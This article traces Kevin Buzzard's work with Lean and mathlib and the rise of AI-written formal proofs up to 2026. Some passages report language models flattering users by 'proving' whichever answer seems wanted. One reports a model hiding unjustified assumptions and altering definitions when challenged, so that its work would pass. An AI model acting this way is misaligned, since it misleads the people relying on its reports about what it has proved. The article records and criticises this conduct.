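# Kevin Buzzard on formal proof libraries and trustworthy AI mathematics

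## Lean, mathlib and how Buzzard came to them, 2017 to 2024

Kevin Buzzard is a professor of pure mathematics at Imperial College London. He works in algebraic number theory, the field behind the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He was a student of Richard Taylor, who completed that proof with Andrew Wiles in the 1990s. Buzzard won the London Mathematical Society's Whitehead Prize in 2002 and its Senior Berwick Prize in 2008, according to the Wikipedia entry *Kevin Buzzard*. Since 2017 he has argued that mathematicians should write their definitions, theorems and proofs in a language that a computer can check. The programs that check them are called proof assistants, or interactive theorem provers, and writing mathematics for them is called formalization. Buzzard uses and promotes the proof assistant Lean. Most mathematics in Lean builds on a shared library, mathlib.

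Formal proof libraries matter more now that AI systems write proofs. A language model can produce plausible mathematical prose faster than anyone can referee it. A proof assistant can check an argument regardless of who or what wrote it, but only after the mathematical objects in the argument have been defined in the assistant's language. The library supplies those definitions.

### From distrust to a database

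Buzzard's early case for proof assistants started from his distrust of the pure mathematics literature. In *What is the Xena project?*, his introduction to the blog and student club he founded in 2017, he complained that results in pure mathematics increasingly depend on theorems whose proofs are unpublished, sketchy or in places wrong. Mathematicians rely on unnamed experts to tell them which papers to believe. He feared that within 20 years, as fashions changed and experts left their fields, some proofs might become impossible to reconstruct.

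In *What makes a mathematician tick?*, a talk to proof-assistant researchers, Buzzard (2019) said that expert "elders" judge new work largely by intuition. He believed that no living person knew every detail of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but he didn't doubt the theorem. The proof comes in separate parts, which makes it much easier to judge, and he granted that the elders' methods had worked for hundreds of years.

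Buzzard learned of Lean through Thomas Hales, who had proved the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres. The referees could not fully certify the proof, so Hales led a team that spent about 12 years formalizing it. In 2017 he gave a talk in Cambridge proposing a computer-readable database of the statements of mathematical theorems, without their proofs. In a 2022 podcast interview, *Can Computers Be Mathematicians?*, Buzzard told Steven Strogatz that when someone asked Hales which system he would use, Hales named Lean, which Buzzard had never heard of. Buzzard looked it up and was soon hooked, because Lean turned mathematics into a puzzle game. He stopped playing other computer games.

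Buzzard first wanted Lean for teaching. His club met on Thursday nights. In *The future of mathematics?*, he recalled that only two students, Chris Hughes and Kenny Lau, lasted through the first term, and that both became better at Lean than he was.

He later dropped the argument from errors, at least in its simple form. In *What is the point of computers?*, his paper for the 2022 International Congress of Mathematicians, Buzzard (2021) wrote that it "does not stand up to much scrutiny". Experts know which results to rely on, and they can repair most mistakes. A proof assistant cannot settle the worst disputes. Critics of Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture say that one corollary lacks detail, and nobody can formalize the missing details until someone supplies them.

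That left Hales's database, which Buzzard expected to power tools that would search the literature, fill in routine lemmas and suggest counterexamples within ten years. He did not expect an automatic mathematician, and promised to eat his hat if, in the same period, a computer "all by itself" proved the Riemann hypothesis or any open problem of interest to mainstream pure mathematicians.

### How Lean checks a proof

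A small example contains all the parts. Buzzard (2023), in *Will computers prove theorems?*, a lecture for undergraduates organized with the London Mathematical Society, used Lean to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. In current Lean the theorem can look like this:

```
theorem infinitely_many_primes (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Nat.Prime p :=
  Nat.exists_infinite_primes n
```

Lean first needs a definition of a prime, which mathlib provides as `Nat.Prime`. A prime is a natural number other than 1 that is a product of two natural numbers only when one of them is 1. The formal statement comes next and runs up to the `:=` sign. It means that for every natural number n there is a prime p that is at least n, which implies that there are infinitely many primes.

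Everything after `:=` is the proof, here a single call to a theorem already in mathlib. In the lecture Buzzard used a tactic, a small program that constructs pieces of proof, to search the library for the theorem. He called this cheating. A person had already translated a variant of Euclid's argument into Lean. That argument takes the smallest prime factor p of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The prime p must be larger than n, because otherwise it would also divide n! and therefore 1, which is impossible.

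Expanding (x + y)² from the axioms of mathematics takes about 20 lines, Buzzard told Strogatz, and nobody would formalize anything serious at that rate. Another tactic, `ring`, does it in one line.

When Lean compiles the file, it expands the statement and proof into a fully explicit form. Lean's logic is a type theory, in which every expression has a type. For example, 37 has the type "natural number". A statement is itself a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type, so checking a proof means checking that an expression has the right type. A small part of Lean called the kernel does this final check. Trust in the system depends on the kernel, whose code is short enough for a sceptic to read. Buzzard (2024) notes in *Mathematical reasoning and the computer* that, as a further safeguard, anyone can write a separate checker in a different language, run it on a different machine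 and feed it the same finished proof.

Every proof in Lean ultimately rests on axioms, which are assumed without proof. Lean can list the axioms used by any theorem. Ordinary mathematics in mathlib uses three standard ones, including a form of the axiom of choice. A user can also add other assumptions or leave a gap in a proof with the placeholder `sorry`. Massot notes in *Why formalize mathematics?* that the software reports these unchecked parts and continues, but that the guarantee is weaker because they may contain errors.

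None of this compares the formal statement with what a mathematician had in mind. Suppose that the author of the example typed an arrow, meaning "implies", in place of the sign ∧, meaning "and":

```
∃ p, n ≤ p → Nat.Prime p
```

This asks only for some p that is prime *if* it is at least n. The number 2 is prime whatever n is, so p = 2 always works. Lean would accept that proof under the same name, `infinitely_many_primes`, but the theorem would not show that large primes exist. A wrong definition outside the theorem statement causes the same problem. If `Nat.Prime` meant "odd number", the original statement would still compile but would be trivial to prove. With either misformalization, the kernel correctly checks a proof of the wrong statement.

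A formal question can be wrong in subtler ways than a typo. Buzzard gives the example of a competition problem that asks for the smallest number with some property, where the expected answer is something like 37. "The number n, where n is the smallest number with that property" is logically correct but useless, and it isn't obvious how to write a formal question that rules out this answer without giving away the expected one.

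### The library

How much Lean can prove in one line depends on what people have put into mathlib. Buzzard followed the first example with a harder one, that infinitely many primes end in 7. Euclid's argument doesn't work here, because a number ending in 7 need not have a prime factor ending in 7 (57 is 3 times 19). Lean still had a proof, about 150 kilobytes long. Mario Carneiro, one of mathlib's first maintainers, wrote it for another proof assistant, Metamath, and also wrote the program that translated it into Lean. The same search would find no proof of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, a famous open problem about equations known as elliptic curves.

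Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. In 2017 its developers moved most of the mathematics out of the core program into a separate library, mathlib, which then held groups, rings, topological spaces, the rational numbers and little else. Volunteers write it, from undergraduates to professors, and by 2021 there were more than 200 of them. Maintainers, who are experienced members of the community, review each proposed change before it goes in. Lean has already checked the proofs by then, so the maintainers can concentrate on whether the definitions are right and will work with the rest of the library, which Lean cannot check.

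That second test is demanding because mathlib is a single connected body of code. It has one definition of a group and one of the real numbers, and every later result must use them. Buzzard explains that its authors also aim for "the correct generality", so they developed calculus in many variables first and deduced the one-variable case from it. This approach makes mathlib a good foundation but a poor textbook, and it slows the work. *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* (Buzzard, 2026) reports that the definition of a Riemannian manifold, a curved space with a notion of distance, took many months of thought, experiment and review. By April 2026, after eight and a half years, the library had reached 2.25 million lines.

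### Perfectoid spaces and Scholze's challenge

Most of the celebrated formalizations before 2017 concerned long proofs about simple objects, such as finite groups, maps and spheres, and computer scientists had done most of the work. In 2019 Buzzard observed that no proof assistant could easily even state the theorems that had earned the 2018 Fields Medals, because the people who understood the definitions didn't use the software.

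Buzzard, Patrick Massot and Johan Commelin set out to show that the gap could be closed. They chose perfectoid spaces, geometric objects that Peter Scholze had introduced and that helped win him a Fields Medal in 2018. The three finished the definition in May 2019, after eight months and about 16,000 lines of code. The code is long partly because a modern definition contains theorems. A perfectoid space looks locally like a certain model space, and before Lean will accept that definition, someone must prove that the model space has all the structure the definition requires.

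Buzzard admits that the project was partly a publicity stunt. It proved no serious theorem about perfectoid spaces, and the only example it constructed was the empty one. But it left mathlib with most of the general topology in Bourbaki, the standard French treatise, and it attracted young number theorists to Lean.

In July 2019 Scholze worked out, almost entirely in his head, a proof on which his new theory with Dustin Clausen depended. He was not sure of it, and he suspected that nobody else had read it closely. Buzzard's study group at Imperial had skipped the details. Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* recounts how Scholze used Buzzard's blog in December 2020 to challenge the formalizers to check the theorem, under the name Liquid Tensor Experiment. Commelin led the work, cutting the proof into pieces and posting them on the Lean community's forum for anyone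 with the right expertise. According to Topos Institute (2022), this division of labour works because the proof checker ensures that the parts fit together, so contributors need not understand the big picture.

On 29 May 2021 Lean accepted the part that had worried Scholze most, and he said he was satisfied. The team, now led by Commelin and Adam Topaz, finished formalizing the whole theorem in July 2022. Commelin also found that the proof did not need a deep result from topology that Scholze and Clausen had cited.

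Buzzard took the experiment as substantial evidence that people could now formalize any pure mathematics, given time. It is strong evidence of what Lean can express, but less encouraging about the effort required, since one theorem took 19 months, with about a dozen mathematicians working on the first half and Scholze available to answer their questions.

### The Fermat project

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The theorem takes one line to state in Lean, but its proof runs to two or three thousand pages when written out in full. In 2022 Buzzard estimated that formalizing the proof would take hundreds of person-years. In 2024 he won a grant to begin. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, is paying for the project until September 2029.

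In 2023 Buzzard planned to prove in Lean that a precise list of results known by the end of the 1980s implies Fermat's Last Theorem. He chose this goal, which is more modest than the project's name suggests, because formalizations until then had covered a few hundred pages at most. Buzzard compares the task to formalizing the papers of Wiles and of Taylor and Wiles, about 150 pages, without formalizing their references. One assumed result is Barry Mazur's 1978 theorem on elliptic curves. The finished theorem would be conditional, of the kind Massot describes, with its unproved assumptions stated explicitly. The route is a modern variant of the original proof. Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, the project's public page, credits Taylor with planning almost all of it in discussions with Buzzard.

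In 2019 Buzzard told proof-assistant researchers that most mathematicians would not care about a formal proof of a theorem they already accept, since it would teach them nothing new. He now gives four reasons for spending years on one. The project tests what Lean can do. It would make the proof something that a reader can explore interactively. It brings into Lean the objects of the Langlands program, a web of conjectures linking number theory to other fields, whose central questions remain open. And part of him "just wants to check that everything is OK", though he asks people not to take that reason too seriously.

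The Langlands reason is the strongest, because the machinery behind the theorem has many applications even though the theorem itself has none. Even stating the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture requires that machinery. The conjecture refers to the value of a function at a point where the function's defining sum is not known to converge, and the only known way to extend the function to that point uses the full version of the result that Wiles proved in part. Accordingly, Buzzard spent most of 2025 working with collaborators on a finiteness theorem about automorphic forms, which are central objects in the Langlands program. Under his own rules he could have assumed the theorem, because it dates from the 1960s, but he proved it to get the definitions into mathlib.

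## Buzzard's case for joining language models to Lean, and the missing definitions, 2025 to early 2026

While Buzzard's group was adding these definitions to mathlib by hand, AI companies were announcing that language models could solve hard mathematical problems. Buzzard replied in posts on his Xena blog between early 2025 and February 2026. He thought mathematicians could not rely on proofs that a language model wrote in English, and that the models should write their proofs in Lean so that a computer could check them. But Lean could not yet express most of the questions that research mathematicians ask, and he did not trust AI to write the missing definitions.

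### One false step breaks a proof

Buzzard (2025) described a small test of four language models in *Think of a number: an update*, a post from about March of that year. He asked each for the dimension of the space of modular forms of level Γ₀(5¹⁰⁰) and weight 3¹⁰⁰. Modular forms are highly symmetric functions that play a central part in Wiles's proof, and the dimension counts how many independent ones there are. The textbook formula gives 0 if the weight is odd, and otherwise a messy expression in the level and the weight. The dimension is 0 for odd weights because a form f of weight k must satisfy f(z) = (−1)ᵏf(z), so when k is odd, f equals its own negative and must be zero. Since 3¹⁰⁰ is odd, the answer is 0. All four models used the messy expression and gave a gigantic number.

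Buzzard linked the mistake to how mathematicians write. A textbook may state on its first page that all its rings are Noetherian, a finiteness condition, and never mention it again. A model trained on that book can then apply the book's methods where the condition fails. One question put to four models is weak evidence, and Buzzard granted that he might not have tried enough systems.

Small errors matter more in mathematics than in most writing because each step of a proof depends on earlier ones. Kontorovich (2025), a number theorist at Rutgers, gave an example in *The Shape of Math To Come*. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, the chance that it gets 1,000 steps right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. He accepted that better models might manage much longer chains, so he imagined an AI that writes 100 papers a day, of which 99 are correct. He would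 not use it, because he would have to read all 100 to find the bad one. He would rather have ten papers a year, each with a formal proof attached.

Buzzard's second worry was about good faith. In *Formal or not formal?*, posted on 22 October 2025, he observed that mathematicians almost never submit a proof they believe to be wrong, and that referees read with this in mind. Mathematicians also spend much of their time stuck, and the right answer to many research questions is "I don't know". A language model will usually produce an argument anyway, and tends to favour the conclusion the user seems to want. Buzzard once asked a model a yes-or-no question and received a "proof" that the answer was yes. When he pointed out a flaw, it "proved" that the answer was no. Journal editors were telling him about a flood of plausible papers written by language models, some of which did not disclose that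 a model had written them.

He was also unsure whether models would ever do original research reliably, but evidence against that doubt soon appeared. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a challenge held that February. Entrants had a week to get their models to solve ten research-level questions, which mathematicians had chosen because they were unlikely to be in the training data. With varying amounts of human help, the models solved more than half. That is far better than what Buzzard had seen in 2025, but Kontorovich's difficulty remains, because someone still had to find out which solutions were right.

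### Numbers and medals

AI companies often measured progress with questions whose answers are whole numbers, because a computer can mark the answers. The best known set of research-level questions was FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI. Buzzard objected that mathematicians mostly look for patterns and prove theorems, and that many areas of mathematics don't produce such questions. But a written proof needs an expert to mark it, which is slow and expensive. He saw this as another reason to use Lean, which can mark proofs automatically.

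Buzzard had tried to make a better set from hard questions in number theory. Colleagues sent him 16, some without answers, and then the submissions stopped. He conceded that even a successful version would have had the fault he was complaining about. By October he was mocking a scoring scheme that counted a FrontierMath problem as solved if any of many AI agents ever gave the right answer, and he offered as his own entry a four-line program that prints the whole numbers from 0 upward forever.

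The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest in which school students write proofs for six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores for models that wrote in English. ByteDance and Harmonic announced gold-medal scores for systems that wrote mainly in Lean, although ByteDance's first attempt earned only a silver. In *AI at IMO 2025: a round-up*, posted on 3 August 2025, Buzzard complained that the organizers had set no rules for AI, which left companies free to "both set and mark their own homework". Former contestants graded OpenAI's solutions without the official mark scheme, which is secret. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* quotes the contest's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that the organization "cannot validate the methods". However, DeepMind published a statement from Dolinar confirming that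 DeepMind had reached the gold-medal standard.

Buzzard summed up the year's progress as one point, since DeepMind had finished one point below the gold threshold in 2024 and the 2025 systems scored exactly at it. This understates the change, because in 2024 people had to translate the problems for DeepMind's systems, which then ran for days, while in 2025 OpenAI's model took the questions in English. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives a better reason for caution. The five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth was much harder than any problem AI had solved.

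Olympiad problems need only school methods, and Buzzard dismissed social-media predictions that the Riemann hypothesis would be next as "simply way off". The olympiad results gave little support to those predictions, but AI helped prove the hypothesis 15 months later.

### The missing definitions

By October 2025 Buzzard thought it far more plausible that research proofs would come from a language model joined to Lean than from a language model alone. People would then only have to check the formal statement, provided Lean could express it.

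Buzzard went through recent issues of the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, and listed the definitions that the main theorems needed. Those he found missing from every proof assistant included Tate–Shafarevich groups, Calabi–Yau varieties, algebraic stacks, automorphic representations, compactly supported étale cohomology, Jacobians and Maass forms. He wrote that graduate students around the world use these objects every day.

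Renaissance Philanthropy, a funder of AI-for-mathematics projects, was paying for this work. In July 2025 Buzzard had advertised for four postdoctoral researchers to formalize statements, without proofs, from recent issues of top journals. He gave two reasons on Bluesky (xenaproject, 2025). The statements would be a hard test for AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean, and writing them would force his group to add the definitions researchers now use. The plan resembles the database of theorem statements Hales had proposed in 2017. By February 2026 the collection was still too small to publish, mainly because of missing definitions. Extrapolating from the *Annals*, Buzzard guessed that fewer than 1,000 more definitions would be enough to state all the big new theorems in every area.

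People in the AI industry also called mathlib the bottleneck, but often for a different reason. Someone at a technology company had told Buzzard that the library was too small for a model to learn from, because it had millions of lines of code and a model could use billions. More Lean code about prime numbers would help with that shortage, but it wouldn't help a mathematician state a theorem about algebraic stacks.

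Kontorovich could not formally state most of the theorems that interested him either. He said the literature and the library were both growing exponentially, but the literature was growing faster, so people working by hand would never catch up. He concluded that AI had to help write the library.

Work on Paul Erdős's problems showed what language models could do in Lean where the definitions already existed. Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician, left hundreds of open questions, and Thomas Bloom's website lists more than 1,100 of his problems. They can be very hard to solve but, as Buzzard noted, they are always easy to state. In October 2025 Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon announced a solution to problem 707. They worked out the mathematics first, then had ChatGPT write the whole proof in Lean, which neither of them knew how to write.

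Six weeks later this method was out of date. *Formalization of Erdős problems* (Alexeev, 2025), a guest post on Buzzard's blog, describes an almost automatic replacement. Alexeev picks a problem that someone has already solved, and ChatGPT writes out the solution. Aristotle, Harmonic's AI system, translates it into Lean. A program then attaches the proof to a formal statement from Formal Conjectures, a public collection that Google DeepMind started, and Lean checks the result. The process had worked about ten times, and Aristotle usually needed a few hours. By comparison, Bloom and Bhavik Mehta spent about six months in 2022 formalizing Bloom's solution to problem 47.

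Buzzard pointed out that the Erdős problems that AI had solved usually had proofs of a page or two that used no advanced machinery. Alexeev also credited the people who had carefully collected the problems in both English and Lean. He expected other fields to see similar results once they had the definitions, which supports Buzzard's diagnosis.

### Wrong definitions that compile

AI could formalize proofs quickly, but asking it for definitions as well was risky because Lean would accept even a wrong definition of a prime. Buzzard expected the same problem with harder objects. If a model omits or garbles an axiom in a definition, the code will probably still compile.

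A group is a simple example. It is a set with a multiplication, an element called the identity that leaves everything unchanged, and an inverse for each element. A careless author might define it like this:

```
class MyGroup (G : Type) where
  mul : G → G → G
  one : G
  inv : G → G
  one_mul : ∀ a, mul one a = a
  mul_one : ∀ a, mul a one = a
  inv_mul : ∀ a, mul (inv a) a = one
  mul_inv : ∀ a, mul a (inv a) = one
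```

Lean accepts this, but the definition omits associativity, the rule that (ab)c = a(bc), so it admits things that are not groups. One example has three elements, e, a and b, where e is the identity and aa, ab, ba and bb all equal e. It satisfies every line of the definition, but (aa)b is b while a(ab) is a, and a has two different inverses, which cannot happen in a group.

Trying to prove a theorem that depends on the right definition can catch the mistake. There is only one group with three elements, up to renaming the elements. The example above would be a second, so nobody could prove that theorem for `MyGroup`. A definition can also be too strict. If the author had included associativity but added the rule ab = ba, the theorem about three elements would still hold, but the definition would exclude one of the two groups with six elements. A theorem that lists every object of some kind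 can expose both sorts of error.

Buzzard suggested this kind of test for connected reductive groups, such as the group of invertible n × n matrices. Lean needs a definition of these groups before it can express automorphic representations, and therefore the main conjectures of the Langlands program. In his February 2026 post *Accelerating mathematics*, he recalled being asked what would convince him that an AI-written definition was correct. He answered that he would want a formal proof of the theorem that classifies these groups over an algebraically closed field (one where every non-constant polynomial has a root, such as the complex numbers). That proof would itself be a very long project, and he thought AI could not manage it alone.

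Even this test would miss some errors. In *sloplib*, a discussion he started on the Lean community's forum, Buzzard (2026) quoted advice on the definition from Brian Conrad, an expert on these groups. Conrad warned against one tempting definition because it gives the wrong answer over imperfect fields. Algebraically closed fields are never imperfect, so the classification theorem would not reveal the mistake.

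Alexeev found that misformalization was more common than he had expected, even for problems that are easy to state. The Lean version of problem 480 required m ≠ 0 where it should have required n ≠ 0. Aristotle found a counterexample that relied on this error and on mathlib's convention of giving meaningless expressions a value (for instance, 1/0 = 0). In problem 56, the conjecture itself lacked a hypothesis that readers had taken for granted. Mathematicians had disproved the intended version in 1994 with a counterexample involving the number 212, but Aristotle disproved the literal version with numbers as small as 2. Alexeev made an off-by-one error when he added the missing hypothesis.

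Problem 124 was probably misstated before anyone wrote it in Lean. Alexeev gave Aristotle several open problems one Friday night and woke to an email saying that it had solved this one. The proof was correct, short and, in Alexeev's view, beautiful. But although Erdős had listed the problem as open in 1997, he had probably meant to ask something else. In 1996 he and three colleagues had published a version with different hypotheses, which still appeared to be open.

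### Who should write the library?

Humans had so far written almost all of mathlib's advanced definitions. Buzzard had contributed elliptic curves, and Chris Birkbeck had contributed modular forms. But universities reward new theorems, and few will employ someone to build a library. Adding the Langlands program to Lean also requires expertise in both. Buzzard was training students and postdocs to do this, but technology companies kept hiring them.

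The code that people did write had to wait for review. Mathlib had more than 1,300 open contributions in early 2025 and more than 2,000 a year later. The Mathlib Initiative, which began in July 2025 with a share of a $10 million gift from the financier Alex Gerko, pays experts to review contributions. Buzzard reported a "huge acceleration" in the rate at which they were merged. He thought that more money for the Initiative would help, but its published plans did not mention the definitions that modern research needs.

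Christian Szegedy wanted AI to do the job. His company, Math Inc, had used its Gauss system in September 2025 to formalize a strong version of the prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes there are up to a given size. Poiroux (2025) opened a forum thread about the result, *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, and one of the first replies was "Those are some monster proof bodies". Buzzard also thought AI wrote clumsy Lean code, and he feared that a library built on clumsy definitions would become increasingly hard to extend.

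Kontorovich reported Szegedy's answer, "Math is robust", in the forum discussion that Buzzard had started. Human mathematicians also get definitions wrong at first, but they notice when the definitions lead to contradictions or fail to give the expected theorems, and then fix them. An AI that defined groups wrongly would run into similar problems and try again.

The `MyGroup` example partly supports Szegedy. Anyone who tried to prove that inverses are unique would fail and might look for the reason. Aristotle's easy counterexamples to problems 480 and 56 also exposed faulty statements. But a definition that is too strict makes theorems easier to prove, so it may cause no trouble until someone needs an example that it excludes. Errors are most likely to go unnoticed in the newest definitions, since few theorems depend on them yet.

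Buzzard had taken Szegedy's idea seriously. In December 2025 Buzzard (2025) told the forum that he had "always pushed back" against trusting AI with definitions. On 4 February 2026 he asked the same community what would go wrong if AI wrote and maintained a separate copy of mathlib, which he called "sloplib". Its proofs might be ten times too long, but he estimated that it might be possible to state all the big new theorems in Lean within months instead of several years. At the time he believed that people could easily check the important definitions.

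Most replies were hostile. Joseph Myers warned that the extra length would multiply at each layer of the library, so that results n layers deep could be 10ⁿ times too long. Shreyas Srinivas had spent an evening trying to formalize a well-known theorem about distributed computing with an OpenAI model. The first definitions went well, but the model then added unjustified assumptions to its lemmas, and when he objected, it moved them elsewhere or changed the definitions. Buzzard asked how Srinivas knew that a better, more expensive AI wouldn't solve the problem. Michael Rothgang's objection did sway Buzzard. Rothgang said that finding the right definitions was the hardest part of formalizing differential geometry, and Buzzard recalled that his group had needed three attempts to define schemes, the basic objects of modern algebraic geometry.

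The participants decided to try defining connected reductive groups. Buzzard asked a cheap version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, for the definition, and it left out the condition that makes a group reductive. Justin Asher used a more elaborate setup and noticed that Claude had chosen a stronger definition than the one requested. Szegedy's snags are slow to reveal this kind of error. Neither trial was systematic.

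Buzzard came away more pessimistic. In *Accelerating mathematics*, he wrote that AI-written definitions needed careful review by experts, who were rare, expensive and usually busy. When people asked him how to make mathlib ten times bigger, he had no answer. But in Science News' *Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that*, he said that within five years some tool might be able to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem quickly, and he wondered whether AI would one day "eat the literature".

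## AI systems formalize research mathematics, May to September 2026

Buzzard's February pessimism did not last through the summer. Between May and September 2026, AI systems answered two old questions in pure mathematics, wrote Lean proofs of both answers, and then formalized Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard described the first part of this work in a 20 July post on his Xena blog, *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), which skybrian quoted at length on the discussion site Tildes.

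### The unit-distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős showed that n points in the plane, arranged in a square grid, can have about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs exactly 1 apart, for a constant c. The exponent falls towards 1 as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed δ greater than 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs.

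*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof in which δ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Any fixed positive δ, even one this small, refutes the conjecture.

OpenAI explains the old grid through the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole. The difference between two grid points is also a Gaussian integer and, after rescaling, the points are 1 apart when that difference has absolute value 1. The new proof replaces the Gaussian integers with number systems of higher and higher degree, which can contain many more numbers of absolute value 1. Their points also tend to spread out, which could cancel the gain. The proof therefore needs an infinite sequence of systems in which this doesn't happen, and these come from work by Golod and Shafarevich in the 1960s.

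The model had produced a correct proof in one attempt, in ordinary prose. OpenAI had shown the proof to mathematicians in advance and published their statements that they believed it. Buzzard wrote that he knew many of them and trusted "a few". His first question was whether anyone had formalized the proof, and nobody had.

This result counts against his view of October 2025 that research proofs were much more likely to come from a language model joined to Lean than from a language model alone. It is weaker evidence against his argument about trust. *Remarks* has nine authors, including Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, and several leading number theorists, and few AI-written papers will get such expert readers. One of them, Will Sawin, also simplified the argument after reading the proof, which Lean does not do. He saw that a single prime number could replace the many that the model had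 used.

### A million lines in three weeks

Less than a week after the announcement, Mike Freedman, another Fields Medallist and the chief science officer of Logical Intelligence, emailed Buzzard to say that the company's system had formalized the whole paper. Buzzard and his postdoc Thomas Browning read the code and found that it proved the counterexample assuming certain results in number theory. Buzzard had planned the same kind of conditional theorem for Fermat. The company published its work on 28 May in *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026).

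*Beyond the Library* (2026), which describes a competing system, puts the company's code at roughly 33,000 lines. The competing version has 14,831 lines and assumes the same two results by Golod and Shafarevich. Its authors had to compare both assumptions with the literature by hand.

To remove the assumptions, someone would have to formalize large parts of global class field theory. Class field theory uses the arithmetic inside a number field to describe the larger fields that extend it with commutative symmetry. The local theory deals with one prime at a time, and the global theory deals with all the primes together. The theory dates from the early twentieth century and still has no short proof, and Buzzard estimated that the result needed here takes more than 100 pages. He and Richard Hill had run a summer school on formalizing class field theory in 2025. A year later his student Edison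 Xie had nearly finished the local case, but the global case had seemed like "a fantasy".

On 26 June Boris Alexeev, who works at OpenAI and had automated the Erdős formalizations, announced a proof that assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. Under his direction, OpenAI's new model Sol had written 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, while mathlib had taken nine years to reach 2.3 million. The comparison overstates Sol's achievement, because experts review every line of mathlib and Buzzard thought some of Sol's code was "horrible".

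Lean is also a programming language, so a malicious file could run commands on the reader's computer. Buzzard compiled the code in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of his machine. He found that the code did contain hard theorems of global class field theory. He wrote that this was perhaps when he accepted that large bodies of AI-written formal mathematics were inevitable.

### Definitions that nobody had to read

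In February Buzzard had feared that AI would write wrong definitions and that Lean would accept them. A development of this size needs a great many definitions. Nobody had to check most of them before believing the result, because the final statement doesn't mention them. Kim Morrison had posted a formal statement as a public target, in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*. A slightly simplified version looks like this:

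```
theorem many_unit_distances :
    ∃ ε : ℝ, 0 < ε ∧ ∀ N : ℕ,
      ∃ S : Finset (EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 2)),
        N ≤ S.card ∧
        (S.card : ℝ) ^ (1 + ε) ≤ (unitDist S : ℝ)
```

Here `S` is a finite set of points in the plane, `S.card` is the number of points, and `unitDist S` counts the pairs at distance 1. Everything except `unitDist` comes from Lean or mathlib. If Sol had gotten one of its class field theory definitions wrong, either a later step would have failed or the wrong definition would still have been enough for the argument. Barring a bug in Lean itself, a bad definition inside the proof cannot lead to a proof of a false statement about points in the plane.

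The few definitions in the statement still need care. Morrison notes that the distance has to be the ordinary Euclidean one. On plain pairs of real numbers, mathlib's default distance is the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps. With that distance, if half the points are on the left side of a unit square and half are on the right, every point on the left is exactly 1 from every point on the right. That gives n²/4 pairs, so the theorem would be easy to prove but worthless.

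Alexeev's proof therefore resolved only part of Buzzard's worry. AI could supply a whole missing theory that a theorem needed only in its proof, but if the theorem's statement used the theory, someone would still have to read the definitions.

### A question of Grothendieck

Buzzard soon had another reason to distrust mathematics that AI wrote in English. He wanted the theory of finite flat group schemes in Lean for his Fermat project, so he had ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude Fable write an exposition based on some classic papers. He read it and passed it to Logos, a company that was bringing its formalization tool to his workshop in London in July. On the first day, Logos told him one of the claims was false and gave an explicit counterexample. The models had misdescribed a standard construction, and Buzzard had missed the mistake.

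A group scheme is, roughly, a group described by polynomial equations. A finite flat group scheme has an order, a whole number analogous to the number of elements in a group. In an ordinary group with n elements, multiplying n copies of any element together gives the identity. Alexander Grothendieck asked in the 1960s whether the same is true of every finite flat group scheme or, as specialists put it, whether its order "kills" it. Pierre Deligne proved this for the commutative ones. Mathematicians were still adding cases in 2025, when Torti's *Lagrange's theorem for a class of finite flat group schemes* proved it for a further class over certain rings.

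On 11 July, the day after the workshop ended, a contact named Akhil told Buzzard that Sol had found a counterexample, and sent him a 12-page PDF. Buzzard replied at once that he was not reading informal mathematics written by AI, and asked for all of it in Lean. Four hours later Akhil wrote back that Fable had produced the formalization, which ran to 1,076 lines.

Buzzard scanned the file for anything that might damage his computer and compiled it on his laptop. In less than five minutes, he established that the statement used only concepts from mathlib, that it asserted that a counterexample exists, and that the proof compiled, so he knew that some group scheme of order 4 is not killed by 4.

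Buzzard could check the statement quickly because mathlib's contributors and reviewers had already checked the definition it relied on. The statement used Hopf algebras, which encode group schemes in algebraic form, and he could trust that mathlib's `HopfAlgebra` means what mathematicians mean by the term. If Fable had written its own definition, he would have had to study it, because a definition that is too loose makes counterexamples easy to find. For example, the faulty `MyGroup` from the previous section allows a three-element structure in which aa is the identity, so aaa is a. An unwary reader would conclude that a group of order 3 need not be killed by 3.

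Buzzard did not have to read the PDF or follow the proof. Akhil submitted the counterexample to mathlib at Buzzard's suggestion. Buzzard found it more interesting than the Erdős result, though far easier, with a thousand lines compared to a million for the Erdős result.

### Fifty theorems from the *Annals*

People were still doing most of the work of formalizing theorems whose statements use advanced definitions. On 13 August, Buzzard announced the collection that had been too small to publish in February. *The Annals Challenge*, on Xena, presents 50 formal statements of theorems that the *Annals of Mathematics* published in the 2020s. They cover about 20% of the journal's papers since 2020. His postdocs had written many new definitions for these statements and got them into mathlib. According to its funder, the project, *A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements*, will produce hundreds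 of statements.

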